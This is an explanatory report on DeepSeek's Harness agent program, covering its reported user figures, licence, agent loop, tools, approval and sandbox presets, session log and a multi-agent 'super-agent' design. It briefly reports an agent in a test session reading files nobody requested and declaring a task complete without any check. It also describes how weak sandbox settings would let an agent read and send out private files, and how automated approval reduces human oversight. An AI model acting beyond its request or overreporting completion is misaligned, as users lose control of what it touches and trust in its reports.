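# DeepSeek Harness and its 1.54 million daily users

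## What is DeepSeek Harness, and who made it?

DeepSeek Harness is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model use tools and carry out long tasks on a person's computer. Its maker, the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported in November 2026 that the program had 1.54 million daily users. The company also said it would build an official marketplace for plugins, the add-ons that outside developers write for the program, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026).

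### A failing test

DeepSeek's product page for Harness shows a small repair to a computer program. A file named label.ts contains a function that takes a name and returns it unchanged. Suppose a programmer has written a test for it (a short piece of code that checks whether other code works as it should), and the test requires the function to return "Untitled" whenever the name consists only of spaces. The function returns the spaces, so the test fails. The programmer opens Harness and types "fix the failing test".

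The repair will come from a model, a trained AI system that reads and writes text, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Models read and write in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and companies that run models for customers charge by the token. The model usually runs in a data centre, and Harness reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. DeepSeek's official API is its own paid service of this kind. The first request contains the programmer's sentence, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools, such as ones that read files or run commands. All the text a model receives for one request is called its context.

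At this point the context includes neither the test nor label.ts, so the model's first reply is a short piece of text, in an agreed format, that names a tool and a command to run the tests. Harness runs them on the programmer's computer and sends the error message to the model, along with everything before it. The second reply names a file to open, and Harness opens it and sends the contents. The third contains the change shown on DeepSeek's page, which replaces one line with two. The new lines strip the spaces from the ends of the name and return what is left, or "Untitled" if nothing is left. Harness writes them into the file. The fourth reply calls for the tests again, and this time they pass. The fifth is a plain sentence to the programmer that names no tool, and the work stops there.

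A model that works through a task in this way, using tools and reading their results over many steps, is called an agent, and the software around it is the harness (capitalized, Harness is DeepSeek's product). *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page from the AI software company Modular, describes the harness as the part that keeps the state of the conversation, offers the tools, carries out approved actions, returns the results, and then either prompts the model again or stops. A plugin is a separately installed piece of code that adds or replaces a function of Harness. DeepSeek's demonstration plugin is a small timer that floats above other windows, but the company also built the standard functions as plugins, including the loop that took the programmer from the error message to the repair.

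### "Model + Harness = Agent"

DeepSeek expressed the relation between these parts as a formula, Model + Harness = Agent, in a recruitment notice that 李 (2026) described in June in *DeepSeek急急急缺人！外国人也要*. *DeepSeek缺Agent人才缺疯了！负责人各种贴广告*, a Chinese article by 量子位 on the same hiring round, compares an agent to a car in which the model is the engine and the harness is the steering wheel, gearbox and brakes.

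A model needs the rest of the car because it produces only text. If the programmer had pasted the error message into an ordinary chat window, the model might well have written the same two correct lines, but somebody would have had to copy them into the file and run the test to see whether they worked. A harness does the copying and runs the test. 凌 (2026), in *Harness正式浮出水面，DeepSeek不再只做模型*, adds that a model cannot retry after an error by itself either, because it cannot detect the error unless another program catches and reports it. The harness also provides the brakes in the comparison, because a command the model writes has no effect until the harness executes it, and the user can refuse it before then.

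The formula defines the harness very broadly, as everything except the model. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026), the academic paper behind the plugin framework that Harness uses, lists more exactly what a harness may do: combine sets of tools, control permissions, save the state of a session (one continuing piece of work with an agent), manage context and memory, coordinate several agents at once and provide the user interface. The formula's plus sign is also a little misleading, since it suggests that the model and harness could be developed separately. In job descriptions reprinted by 量子位, DeepSeek called for harness researchers to work with the staff who train the models, so that model and harness would evolve together.

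### From models to applications

DeepSeek is a company from Hangzhou, in eastern China. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, and in April 2026 it released previews of two successors, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, for anyone to download. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was then about three to six months behind the best American models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. The company is backed by High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative investment firm, and this may be why it has put so little effort into selling. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that one of DeepSeek's 47 open positions in June was in sales.

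Most published explanations of why such a company would build an application come from outside observers. Chow (2026), in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*, pointed to the revenue that companies were earning from agents such as Claude Code, the coding agent of the American company Anthropic. Chow also noted that interest in harnesses had grown after Claude Code's source code leaked in late March 2026. 凌 thought that selling access to a model looked like a worse business than before, because the leading models were becoming more alike and their prices were falling.

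DigitalToday, a Korean outlet that drew on a report by Decrypt, pointed out that developers could already run DeepSeek's V4 inside Claude Code for about a hundredth of the price of Anthropic's top model. DeepSeek supplied the model, but Anthropic decided what those developers saw on their screens and which other services they could connect. A harness of its own would give DeepSeek that control and perhaps more loyal users.

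DeepSeek's job descriptions offer a further reason, and they are better evidence than the commentary because the company wrote them for people it meant to employ. Engineers on the team were to treat real tasks from inside DeepSeek as an important source of feedback for training the models as well as for improving the product. A model trained only on finished text has few examples of what happens after a command fails on the seventh step. A harness in daily use produces them constantly. (The descriptions concern DeepSeek's internal tasks; they are no evidence that the company trains on what outside users do.)

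The change came too late to keep Guo Daya, a well-known researcher and core contributor to R1, who left in March 2026 and joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to 钛媒体's October commentary *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员*, Guo believed in agents and found that they had a low priority at DeepSeek. If that account is right, the priority changed quickly, because the future head of the Harness team also arrived in March.

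### Cui Tianyi's team

That person was Cui Tianyi. Cui had studied computer science at Zhejiang University, spent nearly nine years as a developer and researcher at the trading firm Jane Street in Hong Kong, and co-founded another trading firm, TSY Capital, in 2022. Chow took the March starting date from Cui's LinkedIn profile; a later Chinese commentary gives February. 凌 argued that this background suits the job because a trading system must keep running under bad conditions, record everything it does and recover from faults, and a harness must do much the same. This is plausible, though 凌 wrote it the day before the software came out.

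The public first heard of the project on May 20, when Deli Chen, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, invited applicants on the social network X to help build "Code Harness from scratch", with Claude Code as the benchmark. He suggested that the result might be called DeepSeek Code. *China's DeepSeek Starts Hiring for Agent Harness Team* (Liu, 2026) summarised the formal job notices the next day. They were for product managers and engineers in Beijing who would develop a "desktop agent". Product managers had to know a long list of competing tools in depth. Most were for programmers, such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, but the list also included Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The notices therefore left room for a broader product than the coding tool Chen had described.

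A month later the team was still short of people. "I interview candidates every day and post recruitment ads across various platforms," Cui wrote on X around June 20, as quoted in Chang's *DeepSeek’s Harness team races to recruit talent in booming AI agent market*. DeepSeek was now hiring researchers as well as engineers and product managers, in Hangzhou as well as Beijing. The researchers would study open problems such as long-term memory and how to divide work among several agents, and design tests to measure progress. Cui also responded to a rumour that the company would not hire foreigners. According to 李, Cui said that no rule forbade it, but that staff had to be able to work in Chinese, just as American companies expect their staff to work in English.

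On August 1 Cui invited developers anywhere in the world to try the program before its release. Applicants gave their account on a code-hosting site and examples of their work, and those who had already contributed to an open-source agent harness had priority. Nearly 800 people applied, according to *崔添翼的“人民战争* (唐二僧, 2026), a commentary published a few days after the first version came out on August 13. 唐二僧 wrote that some developers admired how spare the framework was, while others thought it crude and well below what they had expected of DeepSeek.

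Chen's phrase "from scratch" is not quite accurate, because Harness runs on Cordis, an open-source framework for loading, connecting and removing plugins. *DeepSeek Harness*, by noze, points out that Cordis is older than Harness. Yifan Shi, the first author of the Cordis paper, belongs to both Peking University and DeepSeek, and Cui is a co-author. The team therefore already had a way to swap parts of a program while it runs, which was one of its harder problems.

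钛媒体 reported that DeepSeek expanded Cui's responsibilities on October 16 by creating a product department under Cui. It combines the Harness team with the teams responsible for the company's website, app and developer platform.

### What the licence gives away

DeepSeek published the source code of Harness under the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence that many open-source projects use. DeepSeek keeps the copyright, but anyone may use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the software for any purpose, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The software comes with no warranty. Unlike some other open-source licences, the MIT licence does not require people who distribute a modified version to publish their changes, so a competitor could build a closed commercial product on Harness without paying DeepSeek.

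These permissions cover only DeepSeek's own code. In the project's README, DeepSeek lists third-party components separately, and each plugin's author chooses the terms for publishing it. The company also warns there, in capital letters, that future versions will break compatibility with earlier ones, so a business that builds on the program should expect to redo some of its work.

Harness is free, but the company that runs the model charges separately for its use, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*. Repairing label.ts took five requests, and the provider would charge for the tokens in all five. The provider need not be DeepSeek. i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the services Harness can connect to, and adds that it also works with models on the user's own hardware. Users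 who run a model this way pay only for the machine and its electricity, not for tokens.

### For programmers, and then for everyone else

DeepSeek launched Harness in August as a preview for "agent harness developers", the small group of people who build this kind of software, and users had to start it by typing a command into a terminal. By October it had a desktop application for Mac and Windows, and its product page presented everyday tasks first and coding second. The page shows Harness working with Word documents, spreadsheets and slides, looking up facts and citing sources, and processing batches of files in the background. In one example, a user asks for a report every Friday at 17:00 Beijing time, based on that week's project notes, and Harness schedules it.

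The same page also shows that users can develop the program by asking it for new features. A user asks in ordinary language for a Pomodoro timer (a clock that divides work into short stretches with breaks), and in 5 minutes and 24 seconds the agent writes, installs and checks a plugin of more than 600 lines. DeepSeek chose these demonstrations, so they indicate which customers it wants but are little evidence of how well the average request turns out. They are also relevant to the November announcement because, as Amplifying notes, DeepSeek's user figures cover work beyond coding, so the 1.54 million users are not all programmers.

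## How many people use it, and what does 1.54 million count?

DeepSeek counted 1.54 million daily active users of Harness as of November 4, 2026. "Daily active users" means the number of distinct users on one day, or the average of that number over several days. DeepSeek included only people who used a model through its official API, so the figure doesn't measure installations and leaves out an unknown number of people who run Harness with models from elsewhere.

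### The announcement

The Harness team published the figure on the evening of November 5. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token*, reported it the same night, and Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* described it as the first user data DeepSeek had released for the program. DeepSeek also said users consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day. Much of the post concerned plugin authors. DeepSeek said third parties had written about 35,000 plugins, and about 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. Besides the marketplace, the company promised a more stable plugin interface and better security, and it invited start-ups and established companies to connect their products to Harness.

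DeepSeek repeated the numbers on X on Sunday, November 8, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) followed. The X post and the earlier one both give the count for November 4, so the X post adds no measurement. DeepSeek appears not to have published a newer figure by early December.

DeepSeek's 60% figure includes both users who have built a plugin and those who have only installed one written by somebody else, and the latter may well be the majority of that group. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活154万、日均92万亿token，要靠插件生态叫板硅谷* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's report, instead describes the 60% as users who had built at least one plugin themselves.

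### From 271,000 to 1.54 million

Two earlier figures accompanied the one for November 4, and together they make a short series.

| Date (2026) | Daily active users | Growth since the previous date | Growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | 271,000 | | |
| October 7 | 429,000 | 58% in one week | 58% |
| November 4 | 1,540,000 | 259% in four weeks | about 38% |

Over the whole 35 days, the number of users grew 5.7-fold, from 271,000 to 1,540,000. This is equivalent to steady growth of a little over 41% a week for five weeks (the fifth root of 5.7 gives the weekly multiplier). At that rate, the number of users doubles about every 14 days.

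Weekly growth in daily users fell from 58% in the first week to an average of about 38% over the next four weeks. But the number of daily users added per week rose from 158,000 to an average of about 278,000 over the same period, so reports of "accelerating" and "slowing" growth could both cite this series.

The four weeks between October 7 and November 4 are also a long gap in such a short series. The number may have risen by 38% every week, or most of the rise may have come in one jump in mid-October, with little change afterwards. The two cases give very different estimates of current use. Four more weeks at 38% would have brought Harness to about 5.5 million daily users by December 2, whereas after a single jump it might still be near 1.5 million.

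Chang (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands* that the number had more than quadrupled in less than three months. This does not fit the series, in which the rise from 271,000 took five weeks, and there is no published August figure for a three-month comparison. The confusion may come from the percentage, since growth to 5.7 times the original number is a 468% increase, and from the time since the first release, which is less than three months.

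### One Wednesday or a whole week?

Journalists disagree about what the 1.54 million figure measures. In a short item on the announcement, 钛媒体 presented it as DeepSeek's figure for the single day of November 4, but described the 271,000 as a daily average over seven days. Yicai Global gave all three figures as weekly figures, for the weeks ending September 30, October 7 and November 4. Bloomberg and 刘 gave dates but did not say whether the figures were averages.

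The 1.54 million figure is more likely a seven-day average than a single day's count. A team that has calculated seven-day averages for the start of a series has little reason to switch to a single day at the end, particularly when it wants to show growth. The dates also fit, because all three are Wednesdays, but this is weaker evidence, since a careful analyst comparing single days would also choose the same weekday.

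For the size of the user base the difference is modest. When a number is rising, its average over the past week is lower than its value today. If 1.54 million is the average for October 29 to November 4, and growth was steady, then the count on November 4 itself was probably around 1.76 million. If 1.54 million is the count for that one day, the average for the week was more like 1.36 million, and the growth since the end of September on a consistent basis was about fivefold instead of 5.7-fold. (Both estimates ignore weekends, when people probably use a work tool less.)

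The averaging affects the first figure, 271,000, more. It covers September 24 to 30, and DeepSeek did not release the desktop app until September 29. 第一财经's news flash *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版正式发布* (2026) appeared at 20:19 that evening, so five of the seven days and nearly all of the sixth came before the release. Bloomberg described 271,000 as the number of daily users right after the desktop version came out. This is correct for the date, but most of the use behind the average was of the older version, so the average is close to a baseline for Harness before the desktop app.

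### Only customers of the official API

DeepSeek can count people who use its official API because their requests reach its servers, but requests that Harness sends to other providers do not. That day's count of users would include a programmer who repaired label.ts with DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the official API, but not a colleague who made the same repair in Harness with one of Anthropic's models.

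A person can use a DeepSeek model without being counted. Other firms can run the downloadable V4-Pro and V4-Flash and sell access to them, and those firms' customers send nothing to DeepSeek.

People who run a model on their own hardware are missing for the same reason. Three days after the first release, the Italian firm noze searched DeepSeek's source code for the names of common programs that run models locally and found none. But Harness can send requests to any address that accepts the right format, so a local user runs a second program that loads the model and answers at an address on the same machine.

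The token figure also covers only users of the official API, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) points out. DeepSeek had used the same limit before the November announcement. 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness桌面端上线，梁文锋开送Token了* (2026) reported a company statistic from September 29 on the share of Harness users with third-party plugins, and it too covered only official API users. Some later reports, including Zhang's *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (2026), gave the total without this qualification.

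Nobody has published an estimate of how many users the limit excludes. According to Zhang's article, customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, used 56 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 between November 2 and 8, more than of any other model on the service. At the daily rate that DeepSeek reported, Harness users on the official API would have used about 640 trillion tokens in a week. Even if all 56 trillion tokens had come from Harness, which is very unlikely, including them would have raised the total by less than a tenth. This suggests that the limit excludes relatively little use through OpenRouter, but it doesn't show how many people are excluded. The comparison also doesn't cover those who connect Harness directly to another company or run a model at home.

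The number of people using Harness each day is therefore probably higher than DeepSeek's count, though perhaps not by much. This assumes each counted user is one person.

### Accounts, keys and people

DeepSeek did not say in the announcement what it counts as one user. When the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 tested the Harness desktop app at the end of September, users could either log in or enter an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. The login was for DeepSeek's developer platform, and Harness spent that account's balance. Harness did not import conversations from DeepSeek's chat app, which is a separate service, so the 1.54 million does not include people who only chat with DeepSeek's models on the web or on their phones.

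An account is the most natural unit, since it is what the company bills. If DeepSeek counts accounts, ten employees who share one count as a single user, and a person with separate private and work accounts counts as two. If it counts keys, someone with one key for a laptop and another for an office computer may also count as two. Sharing makes the count too low and duplication makes it too high, and no public evidence shows which is more common.

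DeepSeek also has to distinguish Harness requests from those of other programs that use its API, and it has not explained how. This is probably simple for the standard version, because a program can include its name in each request. But the count may or may not include users of modified versions that other people distribute under new names.

It is harder to tell whether a scheduled task makes someone an active user. If the person who ordered the weekly report in DeepSeek's example is away that Friday but has left the computer running at home, their account still sends requests to the official API and is charged for the tokens. If "active" means that an account sent at least one request, this person is an active user that day without having touched the program. DeepSeek may instead require some action by a person, but it has not said so.

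What DeepSeek counts as a daily user affects the growth figures as well as the total, because a daily count rises both when new people join and when existing users are active on more days. Suppose seven people each use Harness once a week, each on a different day. The daily count is one. If all seven schedule a task to run every morning, and DeepSeek counts such runs, the count rises to seven, although nobody has joined. Version 0.2, which brought the desktop app, also introduced automated tasks, according to 智东西. Some of the growth in October could therefore come from the same people being active on more days. How much is unknown, but it would take a lot of scheduling to account for most of a 5.7-fold increase.

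This problem will probably grow. Yicai Global reported that the Harness team published an article on October 31 about a "super-agent" that would keep its context between sessions and advance several complex tasks at once. The team argued that current designs limit the number of tasks to what a person can pay attention to. If it removes that limit, a day of activity on an account will be an increasingly weak sign that anybody was at the keyboard.

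A daily count also differs from the monthly counts that analysts publish for several Chinese competitors. Someone who opens a program twice a month is a monthly active user but appears in the daily count on only two days, so a product's monthly total is always at least as large as its daily count and usually much larger.

### What happened in those five weeks

According to DeepSeek's page for version 0.1, the August 13 preview, users had to install Node.js before they could start the program from a terminal. Node.js runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Installing it is easy for a programmer but an obstacle for most other people.

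Some outside developers packaged Harness as a desktop app before DeepSeek did. Snapcraft's *DSH Desktop (Community)* (2026) describes an unofficial Linux app, last updated on August 24, that includes Harness and its own copy of Node.js. By September 25, DeepSeek's own desktop version was circulating on social media, although the company had not announced it. 机器之心 installed it and found that it worked. A user on GitHub, where DeepSeek publishes the source code, had traced the app's digital signature to DeepSeek's company certificate. A few of the people DeepSeek counted in the week to September 30 may therefore already have had its desktop app.

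DeepSeek officially released the desktop app on September 29, with a new page for installing and managing plugins. Eligible users who logged in to the app with a DeepSeek account received a credit of 6 yuan (less than one US dollar), which 爱范儿 said was valid until October 6. 智东西 estimated that the credit would buy about 122 million tokens of typical agent work at off-peak prices, most of them at the large discount for text that the model has already processed. That is roughly two days of use by the average Harness user in November.

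The app and the credit became available together, just before the Chinese National Day holiday of October 1 to 7. If the second figure is a weekly average, it covers those seven days, and the credit was valid on six of them. An easier installation, a free trial and a burst of publicity could each explain the 58% rise that week about equally well, and no published figures separate their effects.

The holiday could have either lowered or raised use of Harness. Most offices in China were closed, which should have reduced the use of a program for documents, spreadsheets and code, but people who were curious about Harness had a free week to try it. If the office closures had the larger effect, 429,000 is lower than it would have been in an ordinary week. The growth in the first week would then be an underestimate, and part of the later growth would be people returning to work on October 8.

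The credit may have introduced many users to Harness, but it cannot have paid for their use in November. It had expired before the four weeks in which Harness gained another 1.1 million daily users, and people who came only for free tokens had no reason to stay.

Plugin use suggests that the new users did more than try the app once. In late September, DeepSeek said that about 60% of Harness users had used third-party plugins. In November, about 60% of a group more than five times as large had made or installed at least one. The wording of the two figures differs slightly, and version 0.2 had made plugins easier to install. Still, the share should have fallen if most of the newcomers had opened the app only once.

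A new model is the other obvious cause. DeepSeek was already selling V4.1 Flash when the desktop app came out, and in October it released an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, whose name suggests a date of October 17. Figures from OpenRouter provide some outside evidence of demand for it. The Global Times, which published Zhang's article, reported 33.6 trillion tokens for the week beginning October 19. By the week of November 2 to 8, the figure was 56 trillion, about two thirds more. DeepSeek's credit and login didn't affect OpenRouter's customers, so the model was evidently attracting users on its own in the same weeks that Harness grew. Some of them presumably also came to the official API and Harness.

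No daily user figure from before late September seems to exist, so it is hard to say how much the desktop app contributed, even at the start. If Harness had begun with 25,000 daily users on August 13 and grown by 41% every week, it would have reached about 271,000 at the end of September and 1.54 million on November 4. This would match DeepSeek's first and last figures without the growth rate changing when the desktop app appeared. There is no evidence that this happened, but 25,000 is not an absurd number for the first day of a program that attracted so much attention. One figure from early September would be enough to test it.

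The timing is consistent with the usual explanation, that an ordinary installer opened a developer's tool to a much larger public. It somewhat better supports a combination of causes, in which the app and the credit brought people in early October, and the new model and the return to work brought more later.

### GitHub stars and npm downloads

Two public counters track Harness independently of DeepSeek's own figures. The first counts GitHub stars, which anyone with an account can give a project by clicking a button, usually to save it for later or to show approval. KOCPC's *DeepSeek officially open-sourced its own programming application, DeepSeek Harness (DSH)* (2026) reported more than 36,000 stars in a single day. Later in August, Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, reported a total of 154,302, and in November Amplifying, which keeps an index of coding agents, recorded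 277,376.

People can star Harness on GitHub without installing it, and the star remains after they lose interest. The same is true of the more than 19,000 likes that Agentpedia counted on DeepSeek's launch post on X. Stars also come almost entirely from people who write software, since few others have a GitHub account. The star count therefore grew earlier than the number of daily users. By the end of August, when Harness was a preview for specialists, it already had more than half of the stars it would have in November. More than four fifths of its daily users in November came after the end of September. This would make sense if most of the newcomers do not visit GitHub, although DeepSeek has published nothing about their occupations.

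The second counter, which tracks npm downloads, is closer to actual use. npm is a public registry of JavaScript programs, and the command that starts the terminal version of Harness fetches the program from there. Amplifying's entry for DeepSeek Harness lists 826,548 downloads a week as of November 8, or about 118,000 a day. That is less than a tenth of the daily users that DeepSeek reported, but both numbers can be correct because a person can download a program once and use it for months.

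Downloads can also exceed the number of users. The same person may download every new version, and Harness has had many. Companies often test software on temporary machines that download everything afresh for each test, so one programmer can cause dozens of downloads in a day. But Amplifying notes that its figure omits other installation methods, copies already stored on a computer, and mirrors, which are duplicate registries that many developers in China use because they are faster. The desktop app has its own installer, so the npm figure is least informative about desktop users, who are probably the group that grew most.

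The download figure does not show growth either. Amplifying gives the same 827,000 for the latest week, the highest week and the four-week average, which suggests that it had only one reading.

Estimates of Harness's popularity relative to other coding agents differ by a factor of 11 depending on whether they use GitHub stars or npm downloads. Harness has 15.7% of the stars tracked by Amplifying's index of coding agents, but only 1.4% of the downloads.

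Amplifying also looks for traces that agents leave in public code, such as a note that an agent helped write a change. It found none that it could attribute to Harness, because Harness works under the developer's own name, and it warns that the lack of traces is not a sign of low use. Stars and downloads confirm that Harness has attracted wide interest and that many people install it. The daily user count comes only from DeepSeek, and Amplifying notes that no independent auditor has checked it.

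## How does Harness carry out a task?

Harness handles every task in the same cycle it used to repair label.ts. It sends the context to the model, runs any tools the model requests, and adds the results to the context. It repeats these steps until the model replies without requesting a tool.

### Turns and steps

DeepSeek's documentation divides this work into turns and steps, according to a technical walkthrough on Habr, a Russian site for programmers. A step is one request to the model, plus the tool calls in the reply and their results. A turn starts when Harness takes up a user's message and lasts until the agent stops. Repairing label.ts therefore took one turn of five steps.

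DeepSeek's product page shows the record of a small test session from August 12, the day before the release. The user told the agent to print a fixed phrase, read two short files and then answer with a single word. Along with this message, Harness sent the model the system prompt (the standing instructions for the session) and a block of current information. The block covered the rules for the workspace (the folder the user has chosen for the work), the available skills and a snapshot of the environment. Each request also includes a schema for every tool, which formally describes what the tool does and which arguments it takes.

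To print the phrase, the model named the bash tool and supplied two arguments, a command and a short description of it. Harness ran the command in 34 milliseconds and recorded the output. The same reply apparently also requested both files, since the record contains no other message from the model between these actions. One step can contain several actions, which reduces the number of requests to the model.

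In the second turn, the user asked for a summary of the two files. The model wrote it without opening them again, because their text was still in the context. It then listed the folder, searched it for a word and read a third file, although the user had requested none of this. Finally, it wrote that the task was complete. In the basic cycle, nothing else checks that claim, so the turn ends even if the model has stopped too early.

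### What the tools do

The tool names on DeepSeek's page come mostly from ordinary programming. The bash tool runs a command in the shell, the text interface to an operating system. The read tool opens a file, grep searches files for a pattern, write creates a file and edit changes part of one. Habr also lists components for web access, planning, workflows, jobs, goals and subagents, and for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Jobs let slow tasks run in the background. Goals presumably keep the agent working toward an aim over many steps, though the walkthrough doesn't explain them.

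DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for customers, found that Harness can start programs on the user's machine or in a remote sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. The model writes the same bash command in both cases, and a setting determines where it runs.

### Approval and the sandbox

Plugins can first inspect a tool call's arguments and reject the call. Harness then applies its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs the tool. Plugins can also change the result before it enters the record, for instance to remove a password.

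The permission rules combine two independent controls: approval, which determines whether the user must confirm an action, and the sandbox, which limits what the action can reach. Habr describes two presets. "Workspace-write" restricts file changes to the workspace and prompts the user for approval. "Danger-full-access" removes both the restriction and the prompts.

The software vendor Verdent, citing the project's implementation notes, points out that the stricter preset limits changes to files but not reading, network access or the visibility of other running programs. While repairing label.ts, an agent could not overwrite a tax return in another folder, but it could read the tax return and send it to a website unless the user refused a request for approval.

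Users can confine Harness more tightly with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files and the network. noze found that Harness includes a launcher for Landlock, but users have to configure it. DeepSeek recommends running Harness in a virtual machine or container with limited privileges, and always requiring human approval for operations that could cause significant changes. It also offers an experimental plugin called "Auto approval review", whose name suggests that software would make some of those approval decisions. That would interrupt the user much less often, but it would also reduce the human oversight that DeepSeek recommends.

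### Four modes

DeepSeek launched Harness with four modes. Standard mode provides the full set of tools and follows the cycle described above.

In Code mode, the model writes a short program that makes many tool calls. If an old web address appears in 40 files, for example, the model in Standard mode would request the edits one by one or in batches and read the results of each request. In Code mode, one program can edit all 40 files, and the model may need to read only the final result. This suits repetitive work, although a mistake in the program can damage all 40 files before the model checks any of them.

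Minimal mode keeps the same cycle but removes every tool except a shell and a file editor. DeepSeek intends it for testing models, since a plain environment makes it easier to tell whether a good or bad score is due to the model. These two tools would be enough to repair label.ts, because shell commands can also search files and run tests.

In Creator mode, the agent works on Harness itself. It can inspect the running program, test plugins in memory and combine them into new modes. Before writing the Pomodoro timer, the agent loaded a skill on plugin development and examined the existing interface.

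### The session log

Harness records each session in an append-only log, adding new entries at the end and never altering old ones. The log contains the system prompts, the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results, subagent scheduling and everything else that Harness inserts into the context. Habr also lists permission changes and the start and end of each turn. According to DeepInfra, the log can be a JSONL file, which is plain text with one record per line, or an SQLite database.

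Harness builds the model's context from its event log, whereas many programs keep logs only for investigating problems later. Habr gives the rule as "Model-visible means logged", so a developer should be able to find any text that reached the model in the log.

Harness uses these events to resume, fork and replay sessions. To resume a session, it reads the log, rebuilds the context and continues. A fork is a second session that shares the first one's history up to some point. A programmer who disliked the repair of label.ts could fork the session just after the error message and ask for a different solution without changing the original session. Replay goes through the recorded events again so a developer can find the step where an agent went wrong. It does not predict what would happen on a second attempt, because a model can respond differently to the same context.

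The log also does not back up the user's files. DeepSeek's list of the log's contents does not mention copies of the workspace. In the forked session, the context would show label.ts as it was before the repair, but the file on disk would still contain the two new lines unless someone had restored the old version. Another drawback of such a complete log is that it records any password in a file the agent opens, unless a plugin removes the password first.

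### Long tasks, subagents and schedules

The context grows with every step because each request repeats the earlier messages and results. Habr reports a limit of one million tokens for V4-Pro and V4-Flash. A small repair uses very little of this, but an agent that reads large files for hours can reach the limit.

Coding agents usually handle this by compaction, which automatically shortens the context. As the context nears its limit, a model summarises the older steps, and later requests contain the summary instead of the original text. The agent can continue, but it may lose a detail that seemed unimportant, such as the exact wording of an error message. An append-only log limits the damage because compaction leaves the original entries in place.

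Subagents can keep the context from filling up as quickly. A subagent is a second agent that does part of a task in its own context and returns a result. To find where a large program handles dates, for example, a subagent can read 50 files and report back in one paragraph, so the files never enter the first agent's context. DeepInfra counted six kinds of subagent in Harness. Two hand the work to Claude Code or Codex, according to i-SCOOP, but both are off by default, and users must install and log in to those products themselves. DeepSeek marks a separate plugin for "agent teams" as experimental.

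Scheduled tasks are experimental too. For the weekly report in DeepSeek's example, the model calls the schedule_create tool and supplies the text of the request, a title, the weekday, the time and the time zone. Harness submits the stored text at the set time.

### The super-agent article

A schedule can start each task without a person, but people still have to divide work between sessions and remember what each session contains. The Harness team, which published an article about this problem on October 31, estimated that one person can follow only three to five active sessions at a time, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026). This limit matters more as models need less help with each task.

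The proposed super-agent would stay online and appear to its users as a single agent. *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构* (李, 2026) gives the example of a user who chooses plan A in a group chat and later switches to plan B in a comment on GitHub. The super-agent should connect the two messages and follow plan B. The user should not have to know which session holds the discussion.

The design splits the work between a Router and Workers. The Router talks to people and tracks and assigns all the tasks, but it carries out none of them and may not even have a shell. Each Worker handles one task in a separate context with a full set of tools, and reports to the Router instead of replying to users. The team found that a fairly light model was often good enough for the Router, but the Workers needed the strongest model available.

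Chat messages, emails, calendar reminders, code reviews and test results can all start work. Most chat messages need no response, so fixed rules discard the majority and a model judges the others. Once a Worker has a task, later messages in the same thread go directly to that Worker. To save context, the system may supply only the first 50 characters of a related message, with an identifier for fetching the rest.

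DeepSeek already uses a super-agent internally to reproduce and fix bugs, respond to code reviews and help develop Harness, 钛媒体 reported. When a colleague mentions a fault in a group chat, the agent tries to reproduce it in the background. It proposes a repair only if the fault is real and the solution simple, according to 钱, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI*. They also describe how such a system could keep running after the user closes their laptop. The agent's cycle runs in the cloud and its state is stored in a database, while a small program on the user's computer provides local access. A separate Watchdog program looks for tasks stuck in a useless loop and tries to repair them. Another component lets an agent take new instructions while a slow tool is still running, but it is off by default.

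The team tested the design in a simulated workplace with about 300 messages, about 20 of which requested work, and ran each version five times. The super-agent completed half of its tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7 minutes. A single session with access to subagents took 29.5 minutes to reach 95%. However, that session never used a subagent under the team's neutral instructions, so the comparison mostly shows that, as expected, working on tasks in parallel is faster than working through them in one session. A comparison with a session clearly instructed to delegate would have been more informative. The slowest 5% is also only about five tasks per version, and the team did not assess the quality of the code.

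Every new task passes through the Router, so it could easily become a bottleneck. When messages pile up, the Router handles several in one request to the model. In the experiment, this cut the model's working time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6. 李 reports that one Router session has been enough for the team at its present size. A much larger organisation might need several sessions, which would then have to share information about the tasks.

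People outside DeepSeek can try dsh-superagent, which the company published under the MIT licence. It works on one GitHub repository and can follow conversations in Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app, according to Constantin's *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* (2026). DeepSeek calls it a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product". The public code differs from the internal version, and according to the README, some ideas in the article do not exist in code yet.

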